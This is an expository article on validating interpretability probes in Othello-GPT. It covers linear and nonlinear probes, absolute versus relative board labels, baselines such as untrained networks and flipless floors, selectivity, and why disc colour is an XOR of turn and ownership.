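# Validating interpretability probes in game-playing models

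## Othello-GPT, probes and what is known in advance

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. One of its standard tools is the probe, a second, much smaller model that learns to predict a chosen fact from the numbers inside the first. Researchers have used probes to look for signs that a language model treats a sentence as true. These readings are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model treats as true. When a probe and the model's behaviour disagree, it is therefore not obvious which to trust.

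Probes are easier to validate in board games because the rules determine the position after any sequence of moves, and a short program can compute it. Researchers can train a network on games, train a probe to read the board from the network's internals, and compare every reading with the correct answer. They can also alter the internals and use the rules to work out how the output should change. Much of this work goes back to Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

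### The game

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 × 8 board. The discs are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, white on D4 and E5 and black on E4 and D5. Black moves first.

The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define a move by "outflanking". A player puts a disc on an empty square so that a straight row of the opponent's discs, in any direction, lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player must then turn over every outflanked disc, changing its colour. A player who can move must do so, and one who cannot passes. The game ends when neither side can move, even if some squares are still empty, and the colour with more discs wins.

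The Federation's sample game opens with Black on C4. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White replies on C3, which puts D4 between C3 and E5 on the diagonal, and the disc turns white again. Black can now play C2, D3, E6 or F5. The transcript so far is "C4, C3", which leaves out D4 even though the disc there has changed colour twice. A reader can easily tell from a list of moves which squares hold a disc, but has to work out the colours.

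### The network

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to continue sequences learns more than surface statistics, meaning correlations among the symbols without a model of the process that produces them. Toshniwal and colleagues had found in 2021 that language models trained on chess transcripts seem to track the board, but they had not looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Othello has simpler rules than chess, but its game tree is still far too large to memorise.

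Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, with eight layers and a width of 512. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens (input symbols), one for each square except the four that are occupied at the start. A game is a string of these tokens, and the model is trained to predict the next token from the earlier ones. The input doesn't include the board, the rules or the colours, or indicate that C4 is next to D4. Passes have no token either, so the sequence doesn't show when a pass changes which colour plays the odd-numbered moves.

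Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, so the training did not reward good play. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona point out in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) that the best possible prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal moves. On games outside the training set, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games by human players, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. That version had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000 including those set aside for validation.

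To test whether the network had simply memorised the transcripts, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. (Their starting position is a mirror image of the Federation's, so the square is different.) Leaving out C5 removed a quarter of the game tree. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never received in training. The test rules out memorised move sequences. It doesn't rule out familiar positions, because some of the boards that follow C5 also arise from other openings, although the network receives only moves as input.

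### Activations and probes

For every move in the sequence, Othello-GPT maintains a vector of 512 numbers. The vector starts out as a learned code for the move. Each layer then reads it and adds something to it, in two steps:

x → x + attention(x), then x → x + MLP(x)

The attention step brings in information from earlier moves, and the MLP step (a small network) transforms the result. The running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer and position for one input. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into 60 scores, one for each possible next move.

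To make a probe, researchers freeze the network, run many games through it and collect pairs: an activation x and the true board at that point. They then fit a small model that predicts the board from x. Li and colleagues tried two kinds. Their linear probe is

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

where W is a table of weights with three rows of 512 numbers for each square, one row for each thing the square can hold. Multiplying gives three scores, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one. Each row of W amounts to a direction in the space of activations, and its score measures how far x extends that way. The nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

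p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer allows answers that no weighted sum can give, such as "black if exactly one of these two signals is on".

A fact is decodable if a probe can predict it accurately from a network's activations, but this doesn't show that the network worked it out. The moves so far leave traces in the activations, and those moves determine the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board even if the network never did. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as one of two cautions about probing. The other is that a network may not use information that a probe can decode from it.

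The choice of labels also matters, because a linear probe may succeed with one set of labels and do badly with another that describes the same board, as happened with Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty (absolute labels). Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead used mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move (relative labels). In the sample game, D4 goes from white to black and back to white, but it always belongs to the opponent of whoever moves next, so its relative label stays "yours". The disc on E5 stays white, so its relative label changes with every move.

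### Edits and patching

An accurate probe shows that the activations correlate with the board. To test whether the board information affects the network's predictions, researchers edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then run the rest of the network and look at the moves it predicts. Such an edit is also called an intervention.

Li and colleagues did this by gradient descent. Training a probe means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the activation, in steps of

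x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted and α sets the size of the step. Nanda and colleagues needed only an addition, x′ = x + αd, in which d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Both groups wrote their change into several layers in turn. Later layers also draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still carry the old board, and they can partly undo a change made at one layer.

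In the sample position, Black is to move. If D4 were black instead of white, Black could no longer play D3, but B2 and F6 would become legal. An edit that turns D4 black should therefore lower the probability of D3 and raise those of B2 and F6. If the output changes as the rules require, the fact is editable. The baseline is the null intervention, in which researchers change nothing and score the ordinary output against the altered board.

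Activation patching requires no probe. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with the values they take on a different input, and observes the result. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, write IntInv(M, base, source, V) for the output of model M on the input "base" when the variable V is set to the value it would have on the input "source". Patching uses values that the network computes on another input, whereas an edit along a probe's direction may produce an activation that no game would. But an activation from another game contains much more than the colour of one square, and patching transfers that other information too.

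### What the rules do not settle

The rules of Othello determine the board after any sequence of moves, and that board is the ground truth for a probe. The rules do not determine how the network stores the board, or whether it stores one.

A network trained on prediction needs some summary of the moves so far, but the summary need not be the board. Brodjian and colleagues make this precise with a notion from computational mechanics, the causal state. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that follows:

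P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

The causal state is the smallest summary that keeps everything useful for prediction. The board and whose turn it is are always enough to predict Othello moves as well as possible, so the causal state can be coarser than the board but never has to be finer. Late in the game it can be much coarser. When one empty square is left, the next move must be there if the game continues, so a network can predict the last move without knowing any disc's colour.

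A researcher who trains a probe for the board knows that the labels are correct, but choosing those labels is still a guess about what the network represents.

Some transformers are built so that no such guessing is needed. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that converts a short human-readable program into the weights of a working transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers, 12 of which encode the input. An MLP block writes a 1 into the thirteenth number wherever the letter is x. An attention head then averages the thirteenth number over the positions so far and writes the result into the fourteenth. For the string x, a, c, x the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream,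 which stays reserved for that variable in every layer.

A compiled model allows a stricter test than Othello-GPT does, because researchers can consult the program it was compiled from, and Othello-GPT has no such program. Suppose someone trains a probe on a compiled model to predict whether the current letter is x. The probe will succeed even at the first layer, before the MLP block has written anything, because the encoding of the input letter already contains the answer. The researcher can see from the program that the probe has found the input and not the computed variable.

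The drawback is that Tracr's networks are compiled rather than trained, and they differ from trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta and colleagues point out, and they show no superposition, the packing of more features into a vector than it has dimensions. Tracr's programs also cannot express a probability distribution over next tokens, and producing one is Othello-GPT's entire task. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a technique. They add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have, in which case even a failure would be hard to interpret.

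In a further experiment, gradient descent learned a single matrix that compressed the residual stream of a compiled number-sorting program into fewer dimensions. All other weights were frozen, and training penalized departures from the original layer outputs. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones, where 1 would mean a match in direction. It apparently stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the original had stored it as a choice among separate slots. I think this is bad news for probe designers, because even such limited training made the compiler's labels unreliable.

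Gupta and colleagues used gradient descent to train 86 transformers to follow known circuits. They patched the same variable in the circuit and in the network, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also patched the parts of the network outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks. But because the researchers chose the variables and trained the networks to use them, these models cannot show which variables a network would learn if trained only to predict moves.

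### Three questions about a probed fact

Othello-GPT has the opposite profile. Its training was ordinary, its board is known and its variables are not. For any fact about the board, then, there are three things to ask:

1. Can a probe read the fact from the activations?
2. Does the network use what the probe reads?
3. Is the fact one of the network's own variables, or is it the researcher's redescription of something else?

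Probes test whether information can be read from a model, and edits test whether the model uses it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, warns that people easily confuse the two. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network on a simplified Othello and found that a probe could read the board from it perfectly, but no edit could steer its predictions.

It is harder to establish that a variable is the network's own, because a fact can pass both of the other tests without being one of the network's variables. In Othello-GPT, for example, nonlinear probes could read black and white, and edits based on those probes changed the predicted moves much as the rules require. Later results with relative labels suggest that the probes were translating "mine" into "black" or "white", which requires only knowing whose turn it is, though the earlier evidence made it reasonable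 to conclude that the network stores colours. Freeborn expects such mismatches to be common, since the variables that networks learn often differ from the natural variables of the domain.

We can check what a compiled model represents by reading its program, but for Othello-GPT the evidence has to be indirect. For instance, Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to every other move. A network could use such heads to sort moves into mine and yours without representing colour.

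## How accurately the board can be read, and against which baselines

Probes can read the Othello board from Othello-GPT's activations with very few mistakes if they have a hidden layer or use relative labels. How much this reveals about the network depends on how well one could predict the board without it, and some of these baselines are surprisingly high.

### The scores

Li and colleagues took the activations after each of the eight layers and paired them with the true contents of every square, using absolute labels. They trained probes on 80% of the pairs and measured the error on the rest. They did this for a network trained on random games, one trained on championship games, and a randomly initialized one with no training. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified.

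| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
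| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes never got below 20% error, and their error was only about six percentage points lower on the trained network than on an untrained one. The nonlinear probes reached 1.7% error at layer 7. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and no standard deviation exceeded 0.10 points, so chance does not explain these gaps. They concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

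Nanda and colleagues probed the same network, the one trained on random games, but with relative labels. They trained one linear probe per layer on up to 3.5 million games and tested it on 1,000 others. The best layer's probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. With absolute labels, linear probes in their comparison reached only 75.0% and nonlinear ones 98.7%. Relative labels help because a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot combine "mine" with whose turn it is to give a colour. Later research, such as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), builds on this linear, relative board.

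These accuracies are per square, and a board has 64 squares, so a probe at 99.6% gets an average of one square wrong in every four boards. At 98.3%, the best result of Li and colleagues, it gets about one wrong per board. One wrong square can change which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues also found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game.

### What costs nothing to predict

Much of the board is easy to guess, so 33%, the accuracy of choosing at random among three answers, is too low a baseline for a probe. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty. Averaged over the positions in a full game, that is about 30 squares out of 64, so always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time. (A footnote in Li and colleagues' paper gives 47% as the error rate of this guess, apparently by mistake, since their main text gives 52.95%.) Nanda and colleagues used a better baseline, which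 picks the most common state of each square at each move number. It uses no information about the particular game and is right 61.8% of the time.

Another easy gain comes from the list of moves. A square that a player has used stays occupied for the rest of the game, and Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the input can separate occupied squares from empty ones. Suppose a classifier did this perfectly and tossed a coin for the colour of each disc. It would score

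0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73

or about 27% error, close to what both kinds of probe achieved on the untrained network. The untrained results therefore look like a reading of which squares hold a disc, with very little about colour.

### Untrained networks

A probe can read some of the board even from a network with random weights, because these weights scramble the input without destroying it, and the probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling. A probe's accuracy on a trained network therefore reflects both what training produced and what the input and architecture provide without it.

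Probes sometimes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied linear probes to a network trained to generate drug-like molecules and to an untrained copy, using the same 32,054 molecules. For every property, the untrained score was within 0.036 of the trained score. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so it had clearly learned something that these probes could not detect.

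*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study of 2009, in which standard methods found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The test trains the same probe on the real network and on B copies with fresh random weights, then computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

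With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The researchers applied the test to BERT, a language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers passed. The researchers add that the other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already available from the codes for individual words.

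Othello-GPT compares well with an untrained network when the probes are nonlinear, with an error rate of 1.7% against about 26%. The linear probes with relative labels are harder to judge. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34 to 37% for their untrained baseline, far below the 71 to 75% implied by Li and colleagues' error rates. Always answering "empty" would score above 37%, so missing information in the activations can't fully explain the low accuracy, and there was probably a problem in fitting the baseline probe. Li and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how much board information an untrained network preserves, but they are for absolute labels.

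### Probes that learn the task themselves

Even when probes are much more accurate on trained networks than on untrained ones, the probe may be computing part of the board itself. Training might give the network a tidier record of the moves without any flips, and a probe with a hidden layer might then work out some of the flips. Li and colleagues found that their nonlinear probes became more accurate as they added hidden units. This would happen if the network stored the board in a complicated form, but also if the probe were doing part of the computation.

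Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. They worked with ELMo, an earlier language model, and probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. No grammar could predict these tags, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as

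selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The nonlinear probe could therefore have memorised most of its answers, even though it matched the linear probe on the real tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

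Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

Papers disagree on how to interpret selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this, that a representation cannot contain random labels and so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. The paper's own method, which uses prompts to probe a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although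 the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes. A representation that identifies the word gives the probe all it needs to look up the word's random tag, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control.

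Othello has no obvious equivalent of a word that a control task could label at random. Giving random labels to whole sequences of moves would not work because almost every sequence after the opening is new, so a probe could not carry the labels over from training games to test games. Every probe would fail the control and therefore look selective. Shuffling boards among games at the same move number would work better, but it would mostly measure what Nanda and colleagues' 61.8% baseline already measures. The more troubling shortcut is to track who placed each disc and ignore the flips. A classifier that receives only this information helps detect that shortcut, but random labels do not.

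### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score one can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score one can reach from everything the network receives. The headroom is the difference between them. For a numerical target T,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

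where O is the simple information and I the full input. Each formula gives the share of the variation in T that the information can account for. The normalised score is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe gets U = 0 if it matches the floor set by the simple inputs, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and a negative score if it falls below the floor. For categories such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracies instead of these shares.

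The ceiling matters when the data become less informative. Garg trained transformers to pool the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the true effect varies between studies. When Garg changed the data so that measurement noise dominated, a probe for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82. The probe's score fell because the new data contained less information, not because the network's representation had deteriorated.

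In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. The difficult choice is the floor. Garg used three sets of features, each containing the previous one:

1. the move number and the position of the square;
2. in addition, whether a player used the square in the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square is from the latest move;
3. in addition, whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

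The third set amounts to the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped. In the sample game from the previous section, Black's opening move C4 turns D4 black, but D4 stays white on the board without flips. White's reply turns the disc white again, so the two boards match. Later in the game they differ much more.

Garg ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 random games and sampled eight positions from each, which gave 512,000 squares. Garg then used linear models, small neural networks and decision-tree ensembles to predict the state of each square from the simple features, and took the model that did best on a selection set as the baseline. The final test used separate games. The probes read the network's activations at the same positions.

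| Floor features | Floor, absolute labels | U, linear probe | U, nonlinear probe | Floor, relative labels | U, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Plus who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The lowest floor, at 0.62, agrees with Nanda and colleagues' 61.8%, as it should, since both use only the square and the move number.

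With absolute labels, the linear probe scored 0.745. Against the flipless floor this gives

U = (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ −0.28

or −0.30 before rounding the floor. A classifier that receives only the placements does better than a linear probe on the network. About 46% of the squares in the sample were empty. If the probe got all of those right, it was right about only 53% of the discs, little better than a coin toss. Even so, 0.745 looks respectable until one knows how many squares were empty.

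With relative labels, the linear probe scored 0.986, and

U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93

or 0.92 before rounding. The placement features identify the owner of a disc only 65% of the time, so most of the remaining accuracy has to come from information about flips.

Garg also ran a version in which the floor classifier, like the probes, was linear. Linear models scored 0.803 from the placement features and 0.986 from the activations. This partly answers the worry that probes learn the task themselves. If a linear model could work out the flips from a plain record of placements, it should have done so from Garg's features. More likely, the network had already computed the flips. However, a different record of the moves might suit a linear model better than the one Garg used.

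Comparing the activations directly with the floor could understate what they add if they contain new information about flips but lose some information about placements. Garg checked this with conditional probing, in which the probe receives both the simple features and the activations, and found that the direct comparison had not understated it. Adding the activations changed a linear probe's accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767 with absolute labels and from 0.808 to 0.989 with relative labels.

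### How the floor changes the verdict

The linear probe with absolute labels recovers a third of the headroom above the lowest floor, which shows that the activations contain information about this particular game and not just about typical games. It recovers none of the headroom above the highest floor, the flipless one, which a probe can beat only with information that the placements alone do not supply.

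The floor could be raised further by adding features that computed flips along rows but not along columns or diagonals. These would predict more of the board, and U would fall. Garg acknowledges that a floor with approximate flips would have this effect. A floor that simulated every flip would equal the ceiling and leave no headroom. U therefore has no meaning without a stated floor, and a researcher who picks the floor after seeing the probe's score can get almost any verdict. Garg recommends stating the target and both sets of inputs in advance, and reporting several nested floors where no single choice is obvious. The relative-label result holds up well by this standard, since U stays between 0.92 and 0.96 across all three floors.

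The score also depends on how well the researcher trains the probe. Garg trained probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original studies, and describes their accuracies as lower bounds. Garg's nonlinear probe with absolute labels reached 89.2% accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues' reached 98.3%. Using the higher figure with Garg's highest floor raises U from 0.45 to about 0.9. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and more data might also raise the floor, but the 0.45 doesn't show that nonlinear probes miss half of the effect of the flips. The correction is smaller for the linear probe. Li and colleagues' best result, 79.6%, would put it level with the floor instead of below it.

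An underfitted floor, by contrast, makes the network look better. Garg's method has also given mixed results on well-known probes of language models, where nobody can compute the ceiling exactly.

### What accuracy leaves open

A low score does not show that information is missing, since a probe trained on different labels may recover it. When two sets of labels both give high scores, the scores do not show which description the network uses. One reason to prefer relative labels is that they work with a simple linear probe. That probe's lead of about a point over the best nonlinear probe with absolute labels is not a reason to prefer them.

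Accuracy on ordinary games also doesn't show whether the network treats a board the same way when different moves lead to it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue in *From States to Dynamics* that a network can predict legal moves and support near-perfect board probes while relying largely on memorised sequence patterns. They cite an Othello network, trained on championship games, that accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. This example only partly supports their claim, because Li and colleagues' best probe on their championship network was not near-perfect and misclassified 9.4% of squares.

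No baseline, however good, shows whether the network uses what a probe reads. Computing U for Othello-GPT requires only the activations at one layer, the labels and the moves. Garg's best linear probe with relative labels read layer 6. If someone deleted layers 7 and 8 and the final weights that turn activations into moves, the network could no longer predict a move, but the probe would still recover 92% of the headroom.

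## What makes an internal representation linear

Linear probes recover Othello-GPT's board state almost perfectly with relative labels but poorly with absolute ones. The relative-label result became early evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent facts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that the term's meaning often differs between papers.

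### Four claims under one name

A researcher who calls a fact linear may be making any of four claims:

1. A weighted sum of the numbers in the activation predicts the fact.
2. Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the fact and leaves other facts alone.
3. Adding several such vectors at once changes several facts, and the vectors do not interfere with one another.
4. The network's later layers normally obtain the fact by reading along that direction.

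A fact can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and stores two facts, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1:

x = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1) = (a + b, b)

Suppose x = (a + b, b). A probe with weights (1, −1) reads a exactly, because (a + b) − b = a. But adding (1, −1) to x also lowers b. Adding (1, 0) changes only a, so the best directions for reading and changing a are different.

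*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general reason that edit vectors and probe weights are different kinds of object. If we rewrite every activation in new coordinates, x′ = Ax, an edit vector v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. These two rules agree only if A preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. In Othello-GPT both objects are lists of 512 numbers, which makes them easy to confuse. Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board by adding their probe's own directions. This was not guaranteed to work, and its success suggests that the directions for different facts overlap little in that network.

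A successful edit does not establish the fourth claim either. Later layers may respond to a vector that no ordinary game would produce, so an edit can change the output through a route the network does not normally use.

### A precise version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned the hypothesis into definitions and proved how reading and editing are related. They start from the last step of a language model:

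P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, and γ(y) is a learned vector for the possible next word y. A concept is something that can vary in isolation, such as male or female, and it comes with pairs of words that differ in nothing else, such as "king" and "queen". The concept W has a linear representation γ_W if the difference within every pair points the same way:

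γ(queen) − γ(king) = α γ_W, with α > 0

The factor α may differ between pairs. A linear probe follows immediately. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ_W

which is a weighted sum of the activation, with weights proportional to γ_W.

Editing requires a second vector, λ_W, which satisfies

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

for every concept Z that can vary freely of W. Gender and language can vary freely of each other, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot. Adding λ_W to the activation makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the choice between English and French as it was. In the example with two numbers, (1, 0) meets both conditions: its product with a's probe (1, −1) is 1, and its product with b's probe (0, 1) is 0.

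Park and colleagues also show that the two vectors coincide if one measures angles in a particular way, with the causal inner product

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Under this measure, concepts that vary freely of each other are perpendicular. Training does not single out this measure or any other, because one can stretch the word vectors and compensate in the activations without changing a single prediction. Cosine similarities between directions, which many papers report, therefore depend on a choice that the model's behaviour does not settle.

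The theorems do not apply directly to Othello-GPT. They cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas the most accurate board readings come from earlier layers. They also assume that the concept can be identified from the output word, as female can from "queen", but the colour of the disc on D4 cannot be identified from a single predicted move.

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that covers such cases. It requires specifying the model, the layer, the fact, the data and a tolerance ε. The fact is linearly represented if some weights W and offset b can predict it as Wx + b from the layer's activations x, with an average error below ε. Whether the network uses the representation is a separate question, and answering it requires editing the representation. By this standard, "Othello-GPT represents discs linearly" is incomplete because it leaves out how to label the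 discs.

### Colour as a product

The labels matter because a disc's colour is the product of two simpler variables. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then c = m × t gives the colour, +1 for black and −1 for white.

| Player to move | t | Owner of the disc | m | Colour c = m × t |
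|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | player to move | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | +1 | opponent | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | player to move | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | opponent | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose that the activation contains m and t along separate directions and has no other information about colour. A linear probe can then compute only a score of the form

s = pm + qt + r

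and it needs s > 0 for black and s < 0 for white. For the two black rows, the scores are p + q + r and −p − q + r, which add up to 2r, so r must be positive. For the two white rows, the scores are −p + q + r and p − q + r. These also add up to 2r, so r must be negative. No choice of p, q and r satisfies both requirements. Logicians know this pattern as exclusive or (XOR).

A suitable threshold could still classify three of the four rows correctly. In practice, researchers train probes to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the four rows are equally common, neither m nor t is correlated with colour, and the loss is lowest when p, q and r are all zero. The trained probe then gives each colour a probability of one half.

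This predicts the score of a linear probe with absolute labels. The probe should find the empty squares easily, since Nanda and colleagues could tell them from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention step, but have to guess the colours. It would then score about 73%, like the coin-tossing classifier in the previous section, which is slightly below Nanda and colleagues' 75.0% and Garg's 74.5%. Part of the difference may come from the turn. The player who has just moved has just turned over some discs, so that player tends to own slightly more than half the discs on the board, which makes t a weak clue to colour. The best linear probe of Li, Hopkins and colleagues reached 79.6%, which this argument does not fully explain.

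A hidden layer removes the obstacle. Two hidden units are enough for one square:

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

If m and t are equal, one unit outputs 2 and the other outputs 0, so c = 1. If they differ, both output 0 and c = −1. The nonlinear probes with absolute labels may have computed little more than this for each square.

The proof does not apply to a network that also stores the product m × t along a separate direction, since a linear probe could read that direction. The low scores are therefore evidence that Othello-GPT has no clear direction for black and white.

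Since t × t = 1, it also follows that m = c × t. If a network stored colour and turn, linear probes would therefore succeed with the labels black and white and fail with mine and yours. In a network that stores m instead, a linear probe trained only on positions where Black is to move should still read colour, because t is always +1 there and colour equals m. Another probe should succeed where White is to move, with its weights for black and white swapped. The representation looks nonlinear only when a single probe uses absolute labels across both kinds of position.

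Whether a representation is linear depends on the variables one chooses to describe it, in Othello and elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

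### Directions with shared parts

Even with the right labels, a list of directions can omit how the features are related. The linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, three for each square, but the list doesn't show that "D4 is mine" shares a square with "D4 is yours" and an owner with "D5 is mine".

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* builds the directions from shared parts. The probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each of the three labels, and a linear map M that turns an activation into a small table of numbers, the binding matrix B = M(x). The score for label c on square s is

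score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

A tensor product combines a vector r for a square with a vector f for that square's label. Multiplying every number in r by every number in f gives a table, r fᵀ. Adding the tables for all 64 squares gives a code for the whole board.

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, this probe reached 99% accuracy, the same as the linear probe. It has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters

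compared with 192 × 512 = 98,304 for the separate directions. Most of the saving has a simple explanation, which the researchers give in an appendix. A softmax over three labels depends only on the differences between their scores, so two directions per square are enough. That alone brings the count down to 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 and accounts for almost four fifths of the saving. The rest comes from describing 64 squares with 52 numbers each. With 64 numbers for each square, the tensor probe can simply rewrite the linear probe in another form.

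The researchers also compressed the linear probe's weights with a standard method that approximates all 192 directions as mixtures of a few directions. At the tensor probe's parameter count, the compressed probe reached only 85%. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor probe, because it was trained on the task, whereas the compression only approximated already trained weights.

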